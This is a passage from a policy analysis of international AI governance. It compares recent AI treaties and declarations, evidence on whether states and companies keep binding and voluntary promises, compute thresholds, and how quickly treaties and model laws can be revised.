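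WAICO therefore resembles a framework convention with institutions but no general duties. Its Council might add duties later. Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a further treaty, though it is unclear how far members would have to follow them. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. With only its 29 founders as members, 20 would make a quorum and 14 votes could pass a decision. Before ratifying, governments that care about their freedom to regulate might want to know what such a vote could require of them.

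The WAICO agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. This should let the organisation start early, but Magliveras warns that it could begin with only three members, two of whom would make a quorum.

Chinese officials present WAICO as a service to poorer countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi called it China's answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres, who attended, called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. Villalobos and Maas warned in 2024 of a rival treaty led by China, and WAICO looks rather like one. But countries can take part in both blocs. Georgia has signed both treaties, and Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa joined WAICO's founders in July and signed a largely Western statement on frontier models in September.

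### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a statement on 21 September 2026, available in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Governments could explore this for years without creating the institution. The word "binding" does not appear in the statement, although some press reports described it as a demand for binding oversight.

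The leaders also want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They use their firmest language for companies, asking them to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. The statement does not legally require companies to do this, so a government would have to pass a law to make it mandatory.

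Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Her signature shows support for discussing a new institution, but it is not evidence that the EU wants a binding treaty on frontier models. The other signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The leaders of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among the original signatories, but other leaders can still sign.

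### The Paris Declaration

France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed a more detailed text in Paris seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but other governments call it a declaration.

Reports differ on who signed the declaration. The official list of 10 November in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The figure of 18 heads of state and government that circulated after the meeting probably includes the company executives. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the list does not include Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

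The signatories make three main commitments:

- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format.
- They accept that everyone involved in AI is accountable according to their role. Governments recognise that the law needs to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.
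- They will share information on serious incidents and early warning signs, and explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

Developers also promise to disclose known risks and to maintain ways of shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". These promises are non-binding and apply only to the companies that signed, but they cover risks at a stage that the Council of Europe's binding convention largely exempts.

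The commitment to comply with safety standards refers to standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so it adds little in a country that has none. Support for outside evaluators applies "where appropriate" and must be consistent with existing practices. The text sets no deadlines and creates no body to check progress.

### The White House Accord

The United States has dealt directly with its companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

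Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates make the accord more concrete than the Paris text in one respect, and it includes Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris.

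The accord is an arrangement between the United States government and companies that made voluntary promises. Under it, the United States has no obligations to other countries, and foreign governments have no say in the standards. The accord could still affect other countries if the auditors' methods became a common practice that foreign regulators accepted.

### The United Nations

The texts with the widest membership come from the UN and require the least of governments. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as the first widely adopted global standard on the subject. Like all UNESCO recommendations, it is not binding.

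The General Assembly has since created an international scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel released a preliminary report on the risks and opportunities of AI. At the meeting, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI and other initiatives.

Hickok and colleagues see in this a growing agreement on rules grounded in human rights. Magliveras, much less impressed, wrote in August that these initiatives could not lead to binding regulation and that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty. Singapore proposed a framework convention a month later, so his claim about treaty discussions is out of date. His claim about binding regulation is harder to dismiss, because governments set up the panel and the Dialogue to inform and discuss, with no power to make rules.

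### Regional model laws

Two regional assemblies have worked on model laws for AI, though neither can legislate for its member states. The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), which brings together legislators from Russia and several other former Soviet republics, adopted a model law on AI technologies in April 2025. The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament has also worked on one.

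It is unclear whether any country has enacted either text. Kazakhstan, a CIS member, passed a general law on AI in November 2025, seven months after the assembly adopted its model law. The timing is weak evidence that the model influenced Kazakhstan's law, because that law also resembles the EU's AI Act in sorting systems by risk, and legislatures often borrow from several sources without naming them.

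These texts show that a group of countries can produce a model law on AI without the largest Western powers. But most of the leading frontier developers are in the United States and China, which belong to neither assembly. Even if every member country enacted the texts in full, the laws would apply to those companies only when they did business in the region.

### Autonomous weapons

Both AI treaties leave out defence. Governments have discussed military AI mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2013 its members agreed to begin talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Guterres has repeatedly called for a legal ban on machines that can kill without human involvement.

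On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

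The compromise kept both countries in the process, which matters because the convention's members decide by consensus, but it also postponed the hardest choice. If the experts finish in late 2028 and governments turn the text into a new protocol, 20 states will have to accept it before it takes effect. The last new protocol, on unexploded munitions, took effect three years after it was adopted. At that pace, binding rules would begin in late 2031, 18 years after governments agreed to hold talks.

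### Speed, depth and the two leading powers

None of the texts in the table includes both the United States and China. The count for WAICO is from the end of July 2026, and the count for the Council of Europe's convention is from late October.

| Text | Form | Governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Treaty, not in force | 20 states and the EU signed, EU ratified | Signed only | No |
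| WAICO agreement (July 2026) | Treaty | At least 37 signed | No | Signed |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Non-binding | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Non-binding, with companies | 1 | Yes | No |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Non-binding | 9, plus 9 companies | No | No |

Legal form only partly explains how quickly governments reach agreement. WAICO is a treaty, yet China took less than a year to get from a proposal to 29 signatures. The Council of Europe needed five years to produce its text, and governments spent 13 years on autonomous weapons before they agreed to start drafting. WAICO was quick partly because one powerful government organised it and joining requires little of members beyond an annual payment. A treaty that limited AI training would require more of its members, and it would lack a powerful organiser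 unless the United States or China championed it.

On frontier models, fewer governments have signed the more detailed text. Leaders of 20 countries signed the Call, which asks for an institution to be explored, while nine governments signed the longer list of commitments in Paris. Five of those nine had already signed the Call, so 15 of its 20 countries did not sign the Paris text that day. Two texts can't establish a pattern, and the guest list in Paris may have mattered as much as the content.

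The United States and China have agreed on general statements about AI. At the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in November 2023, both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI. None of these texts required either government to restrain a company.

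The United States and China have since moved in different directions. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on the day it opened, but the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI and prefers voluntary commitments at home. China has set up and hosts an organisation that most Western governments, including the United States, have not joined.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have gone further than their own government by accepting the Paris commitments on shutdown and disclosure, which no Chinese company has accepted. Their participation gives other governments a way to engage with leading American developers while the US government does not take part.

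## Whether states keep binding promises better

Most promises governments and companies have made about frontier AI are not legally binding. Turning them into treaty obligations would take years, and the effort makes sense only if states keep binding promises better than nonbinding ones.

It helps to separate compliance from effect. A state complies with a rule if its conduct matches the rule, but the rule has an effect only if the state would have behaved differently without it. A country with no AI developers would comply with a limit on training frontier models, but the limit would have no effect there. A government that promises to cut emissions by 20% and cuts them by only 10% has not complied, but its promise still had an effect if emissions would otherwise have stayed level.

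### Easy promises and hard ones

By the mid-1990s a group of scholars had concluded that states comply with most treaties and that punishment does little to explain why. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two of the best known, attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration, or social and economic changes outside a government's control. They recommended technical help, more openness and better ways of settling disputes.

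Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding that compliance is high but not the conclusion drawn from it. They compared judging treaties by compliance rates to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched from Mahler to easier works by Haydn. States also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. A high compliance rate may therefore mean only that most treaties require little.

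On this view, the important feature of a treaty is its depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% and punish cheating by suspending the treaty. A suspension of two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% tariff cut. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Even the threat of ending the treaty for good cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

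The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the logic is the same as in the detection formula given earlier, where a bigger temptation needs a bigger penalty. If every state kept a shallow promise, such as using a shared format for incident reports, that would be almost no evidence that they would keep a very deep one, such as a limit on training.

Compliance rates also leave out undetected breaches. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1975, then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. Other governments had suspicions, but the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992.

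### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

The best-known attempt to separate compliance with a treaty from the treaty's effect concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A country that accepts Article VIII promises, among other things, to let its residents buy foreign currency to pay for imports. Countries can belong to the IMF without accepting it, and the IMF does not directly reward those that accept or punish those that refuse. This makes it a good case for studying the effect of a legal promise by itself.

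The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, while the others did so in 76%. This raw gap makes the promise look very effective.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used a regression to adjust for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans. She found that accepting the commitment made governments up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She attributed this to reputation, arguing that a government that breaks a formal promise alarms the investors it was trying to reassure.

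von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data and noticed when the change happened. The share of countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they accepted the article. The IMF usually encouraged countries to accept only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Acceptance might therefore work less like a medicine than like a certificate of good health.

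Von Stein's method links two equations, one for which countries accept the article and another for which countries restrict payments. It estimates whether unmeasured influences, such as a government's commitment to open markets, affect both decisions. They did, at least among the countries that accepted. After allowing for this, she found that acceptance made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in a country's first year without them, and had almost no effect after that.

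Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that the statistical method was unreliable because it included a variable marking the years after acceptance. That variable predicts acceptance almost perfectly, which keeps the estimates from converging on the true value. They also showed that much of the difference between the two results came from other choices, such as how each study handled the passage of time.

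Simmons and Hopkins paired countries that had been similar, including in how often they restricted payments, for the four years before one of them accepted Article VIII. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 accepting countries. In the year after acceptance, the accepting countries were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 43. Simmons and Hopkins add that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, and that a government that removes restrictions before joining may be doing so because of the treaty.

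Matching has a weakness too, since it cannot account for unmeasured influences. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the dispute with a more flexible version of the linked equations and found both screening and constraint. The constraint was smaller than Simmons had first estimated, but it lasted longer.

So the promise probably did change behaviour, though by much less than the raw gap suggests. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) found that the effect of accepting Article VIII also depended on later shifts in the governing party's orientation. Similar shifts could affect whether an AI treaty holds a future government to the promises of an earlier one. Currency restrictions are hard to hide, because importers notice when they cannot pay their suppliers, whereas a secret AI project would not damage a government's reputation until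 somebody found it.

### A review of 224 studies

Article VIII is only one case. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, reviews 224 quantitative studies of treaties. It finds that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. Poirier and Hoffman summarise these results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

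Some treaties were associated with worse outcomes. The reviewers linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit while facing few consequences for ignoring them.

Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, by which Poirier and Hoffman mean penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. This fits the detection formula, in which catching more breaches achieves nothing if the penalty is zero. The finding is discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on reports and recommendations.

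Two other results complicate the case for a worldwide treaty. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because many governments have to weaken the text to reach consensus. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force. If that pattern is real, part of a treaty's effect comes from governments negotiating and publicly committing themselves, which they can also do with a non-binding text.

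There are good reasons to be cautious about these findings. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the reviewers could pool only about 82 of the 224 studies, covering 53 treaties. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, they converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how big it is. For example, a fall of 1 point with a standard error of 0.25 scores 4, while a fall of 10 points with a standard error of 5 scores only 2.

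Pooling also does not remove the selection problem from the original studies. Some successful treaties are hard to study this way because nearly every country has joined, leaving few non-members for comparison. The Montreal Protocol on ozone is an example, although measurements of the atmosphere show its success.

The finding on enforcement deserves a little more trust because the reviewers' published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists enforcement among the planned comparisons. However, the protocol gives public shaming, fines and legal penalties as examples of enforcement, while the final summary describes enforcement more narrowly.

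### Penalties that hit only the cheater

Climate treaties allow a more direct comparison. An undated conference paper, *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, compares members' emissions with a weighted average of non-members' emissions, after adjusting for what led states to join. It finds no distinguishable effect of the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement, but a sharp fall in hydrofluorocarbon emissions among countries that joined the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol.

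The paper attributes the difference to who suffers when states retaliate. If a country breaks a trade deal, its partners can close their markets to that country alone. If it breaks a climate promise, the others can retaliate only by polluting more, which harms everyone. Members of the Montreal system can withhold trade from particular countries, and the climate treaties have no equivalent.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The Kigali Amendment's ban on trading hydrofluorocarbons with non-members does not begin until 2033, so it cannot have hurt anyone yet. Companies may have acted in anticipation, or substitutes for hydrofluorocarbons may have been cheaper than substitutes for coal and oil.

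If Birch secretly exceeds a limit on AI training and Aster responds by dropping the limit too, this punishment makes the world more dangerous for everybody, including Aster. Refusing to sell Birch advanced chips would hurt mainly Birch. A treaty on training would therefore be stronger if it relied on penalties like the refusal to sell chips, provided the cheater did not make its own.

### Pressure without a treaty

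Two sets of financial rules have changed laws around the world without binding any state. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. Its first accord, in 1988, set the minimum for international banks at 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

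Much of the pressure came from the need for access to markets. The United States and Britain had agreed on common capital rules in 1987, and banks from countries that stayed out risked trouble in New York and London. Investors also came to see a low capital ratio as a warning sign.

Since 2012 the Basel Committee has sent reviewers to compare its members' rules with its banking standards, and it publishes the grades. China and Switzerland corrected gaps during their reviews, and both received the top grade in 2013. In 2014 the European Union was graded "materially non-compliant", the second lowest of four grades, partly because it let banks hold less capital against some derivatives. The EU kept that exemption, and other countries were not going to shut European banks out of world markets over it.

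Basel's standards also weaken when a large member hesitates. In 2025 Britain postponed most of the latest package to 2027, and the EU postponed the part on trading risks. Both cited uncertainty about what the United States would do. Each government feared that its banks would lose business if it went first, which is again a prisoner's dilemma, though a milder one.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, has a stronger way to press countries to comply. It publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, and reviewers from other countries assess both a country's laws and how well they work. FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" until they complete an agreed plan.

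The list hurts countries by making banks and investors more cautious about them. In the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP across 89 emerging and developing countries. The true effect could be smaller, because listed countries often have other problems that put investors off. But governments clearly take the threat seriously. South Africa rushed through two amending acts in December 2022 to avoid the list, was added anyway in February 2023, and got off it in October 2025 after completing a 22-point plan.

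FATF also uses this pressure to support treaties, by recommending that countries join four UN conventions on drugs, organised crime, corruption and terrorist financing. Non-binding rules backed by financial pressure can thus help binding treaties that have little such backing.

The pressure is much weaker on the strongest economies. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating on whether authorities could find out who owns companies, but it never went on the grey list. Congress passed a law to fix the problem. The law took effect in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it.

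A grey list for AI safety would face the same difficulty. It might work well on a country that wants foreign data centres and investment, but it would have much less effect on the United States or China. Somebody would also need to act on the list, as banks do with FATF's, and it is not obvious who would. Insurers, cloud companies and government buyers are candidates, but few of them lose money today when a country has weak AI rules.

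### How faithfully states follow a model law

No state can breach a model law, so the equivalent question is how closely statutes and court rulings follow the text. UNCITRAL wrote its 1997 Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency to make courts cooperate, which makes it a good test. It sets out what a court should do when a foreign liquidator asks for help with a bankrupt company's local assets.

Some legislatures made substantive changes to the text. South Africa enacted it in 2000 but limited it to countries that the justice minister designates. The act took effect in 2003, and no minister designated any country in the two decades that followed. UNCITRAL still lists South Africa as an adopter.

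The model law lets a court refuse help that would be "manifestly contrary" to public policy, but Singapore's 2017 version left out "manifestly". A year later, a Singapore judge relied on that omission in the case of Zetta Jet, a private jet company. He gave its American bankruptcy trustee only limited recognition because the American proceedings had continued in defiance of a Singapore court order.

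Courts can also interpret nearly identical text differently. Under the model law, a foreign proceeding is the main one if it is in the country where the company has its "centre of main interests". Recognition of the main proceeding automatically halts most action by creditors. For any other recognised proceeding, the judge decides what help to give.

Stanford International Bank was registered in Antigua, but its owner ran a fraud of about $7 billion largely from Texas. When it collapsed in 2009, liquidators in Antigua and a receiver in the United States both claimed its assets. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal held that the bank's centre was in Antigua, giving weight to its registered office and to what outsiders could see. In 2012 a federal court in Texas held that the centre was in the United States. The Antiguan liquidation was therefore the main proceeding in England and a lesser one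 in Texas, although both courts were applying the same model law. The liquidators and the receiver settled in 2013.

A treaty would not necessarily have prevented the conflicting Stanford rulings, since national courts interpret many treaties too. The EU's own insolvency regulation also uses the idea of a centre of main interests, but the EU has a Court of Justice whose interpretation binds every member's courts. The Stanford rulings differed more because no shared body had the authority to interpret the text, which Abbott and colleagues call delegation, than because the text was not binding. An AI model law would also contain terms that can be read differently. Two regulators could disagree, for example, about whether an AI agent escaping its test environment meets the law's definition of a serious incident.

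### Whether AI companies keep their word

The best evidence on voluntary AI promises comes from the commitments companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. Nobody formally withdrew them when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

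The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. Scores also varied greatly from one promise to another.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share non-public safety information with government | 2 of 16 |
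| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 |

Companies did best on commitments that served their own interests, such as describing a model's capabilities, which also helps sell it. Protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, is expensive and brings no publicity. Companies averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

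A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because most of them did not require publication and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. The scoring also involved judgement. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the team then settled the rest.

High scores, by contrast, can overstate what companies did. The commitment on labelling AI-generated images and audio had the highest average, 92%, but half of the companies got full marks because they made no models that produce images or audio. The earliest signatories averaged 69% and the next group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were closer to the commitments before they signed. Their explanation is von Stein's screening effect, applied to companies instead of states. The study measures visible compliance and cannot show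 how much of it resulted from the commitments.

It is not clear that later promises have been kept any better. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company said it was meeting them, and nobody was responsible for settling the dispute.

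Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, aimed at the companies they suit, and open to public checking. By that standard the Paris declaration is a partial improvement, because publishing evaluation results in a standard format would make some comparisons possible. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. A company can therefore publish an alarming test result and release the model anyway without breaking its promise.

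Enforcement of the Paris text need not depend on legal penalties. Like the Paris text, FATF cannot fine a country, but it has reviewers and a published list that banks act on. The Paris text has none of these so far.

### Evidence that could settle it for AI

A useful study would have to measure what companies and governments did before they made a promise, and also follow others that never made it. Suppose the companies that signed a voluntary text had outsiders test 60% of their new models before signing and 80% afterwards, while companies that did not sign went from 40% to 55% over the same period. Then 15 points of the signers' 20-point gain would probably have come anyway, and the text would account for about 5.

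Researchers could already compare Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which did. The comparison would be weak because it covers so few companies and because Google and Meta accepted the White House Accord instead. New York's law offers a better test because it turns some voluntary practices into legal duties on 1 January 2027. If a company's conduct barely changes then, either the law requires little or the voluntary promise had already changed its conduct. The company's record from before it made any promise would help researchers tell which.

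Researchers studying governments would do well to start tracking the Council of Europe's convention before each country ratifies it. If new safeguards appear only in the year or two before ratification, researchers will have to decide whether the treaty caused them, as with Article VIII. Comparing countries that ratify with similar ones that only sign would help, as would asking officials which laws they had already planned.

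All of these tests depend on conduct that outsiders can see. Studies that rely on companies' own disclosures will miss the worst breaches. Auditors would therefore need to check a random sample of models, including those that companies use only internally, and staff who report violations would need protection.

Even good data of this kind would mostly concern shallow promises. Evidence about deep ones must come from cases where keeping the rule means giving up an advantage, such as when a developer holds back a profitable model because of a safety limit while a rival releases a similar one. A few such cases under a binding rule and a few under a voluntary one would be more informative than hundreds of published safety reports.

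## Whether the rules can be revised as fast as AI changes

A state can comply with an AI rule and still get little protection from it once the technology has changed. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, shows how quickly that can happen. Players must work out the rules and the goal, and the score measures their efficiency compared with people's. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the test in March, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%.

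The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was still only 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested two months later, scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves their hidden reasoning between moves. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the adapted setup in November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

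These games have fixed rules and goals, so a high score does not mean a model is dangerous. But a dangerous ability could improve just as fast, and most governments need more than six months to ratify a treaty.

### How a compute threshold ages

The European Union and California both use training computation to decide which models need extra safeguards. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

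In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of ability had been halving about every eight months. If a certain ability takes *C* FLOP today, then on that trend the computation it takes after *t* months is

*C* × 2^(−*t*/8).

If the compute needed to match a given model's performance halves about every eight months, as Epoch estimated, it falls to about a tenth after 27 months. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so by November 2026 a developer could have matched a model that was exactly at the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in August 2024 with only about 10²⁴ FLOP. The date is very uncertain because Epoch's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which puts a tenfold fall at between 17 and 47 months.

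DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had already shown the problem in December 2024 with its V3 model, which beat the original GPT-4 on many standard tests with roughly a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training computation. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply six by the number of parameters a model uses at once and by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. For V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold.

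A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as chips get cheaper. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch had identified more than 30 by June 2025. Raising the threshold would exempt models that are no longer at the frontier, but it would also exempt more models like V3.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too much for fixed computation thresholds to work. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds that year as a first filter, because a developer can calculate how much computation a model's training will use before it starts, and officials can then examine models that exceed the threshold more closely.

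Results from 2026 support Hooker's argument. Zeng and colleagues raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13% to 95% without changing the model. They had it write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. The gain might be smaller on unfamiliar games, since anyone can study the public ones. However, GPT-6 Astra made a similar jump between ARC Prize's two setups on private games. Neither jump required extra training, so a training threshold would have missed both.

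Both laws allow for some revision. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In California, a state agency must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change the definition.

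### How states revise a treaty

Amending a treaty by the ordinary procedure repeats most of the work of making one. A party proposes a change, a conference adopts it, and it takes effect once enough states have ratified it. The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for 2013 to 2020. Governments adopted it in December 2012, but it needed acceptance by three-quarters of the protocol's parties and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The Council of Europe's AI convention is stricter and requires every party to accept an amendment before it takes effect.

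The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a faster method after a similar failure. Its 1960 convention on safety at sea required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none took effect. The 1974 convention therefore introduced tacit acceptance for most technical rules:

1. The IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before its safety committee considers it.
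2. The committee adopts it by a two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting.
3. States have at least a year to object, and normally two.
4. The amendment takes effect six months later, unless objections came from more than a third of the parties or from states with at least half the world's merchant shipping by tonnage.

Under the tacit acceptance procedure in SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, an amendment takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. It is blocked if objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from states whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A state that objects in time is not bound even if the amendment succeeds. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to bring in security rules for ships and ports, which a conference adopted in December 2002 and which took effect in July 2004.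 An AI treaty could count computing power instead of tonnage, but this would probably give the United States a veto.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure lets the parties tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and no party can opt out. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment. Adjustments must be proposed with six months' notice. The parties seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries present and voting. The change takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties. In March 2007, several governments proposed a faster phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants. The parties agreed in September, and the new schedule took effect in May 2008, about 14 months after the proposals.

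Aviation sets rules through annexes to a 1944 convention. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, can amend an annex by a two-thirds vote. The amendment takes effect within three months of being sent to member states, or later if the Council decides, unless a majority of them disapprove. A state that will not follow a new standard must notify ICAO of the difference within 60 days of the standard's adoption, so pilots and airlines can at least find out which rules apply where.

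These are minimum legal periods, and ICAO usually takes about two years to develop a standard. After Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, the ICAO Council adopted a standard in November 2015 requiring airlines to track aircraft over oceans at least every 15 minutes. The standard applied from November 2018.

ICAO can move much faster on the detailed instructions beneath an annex. On 22 February 2016 its Council banned cargo shipments of lithium-ion batteries on passenger aircraft, and the ban took effect on 1 April. The United States did not write the ban into its own regulations until March 2019, although many airlines had already stopped carrying such shipments. Quick international revision therefore still depends on countries updating their own laws.

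### Whether model laws are easier to change

Supporters of model laws say they are flexible. Aster's parliament can indeed change its statute next week without asking anyone, but keeping the statutes of 50 countries aligned is much harder.

The model law on arbitration provides the best long record of how quickly a model law can be revised. UNCITRAL adopted it in June 1985 and amended it in July 2006 to modernise the required form of arbitration agreements and add rules on interim measures, the temporary orders arbitrators make during a dispute. UNCITRAL's drafting record, the *Travaux préparatoires*, lists 12 working group sessions and six annual Commission sessions on these amendments from 2000 to 2006.

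UNCITRAL's status list shows how many of the 93 states with laws based on the model took up the 2006 changes.

| Position on the list | States |
|---|---|
| National law based on the 2006 text | 35 |
| 2006 text only in some provinces, states or territories | 4 |
| No 2006 text, and listed law dates from 2006 or earlier | 43 |
| No 2006 text, although the state legislated after 2006 | 11 |

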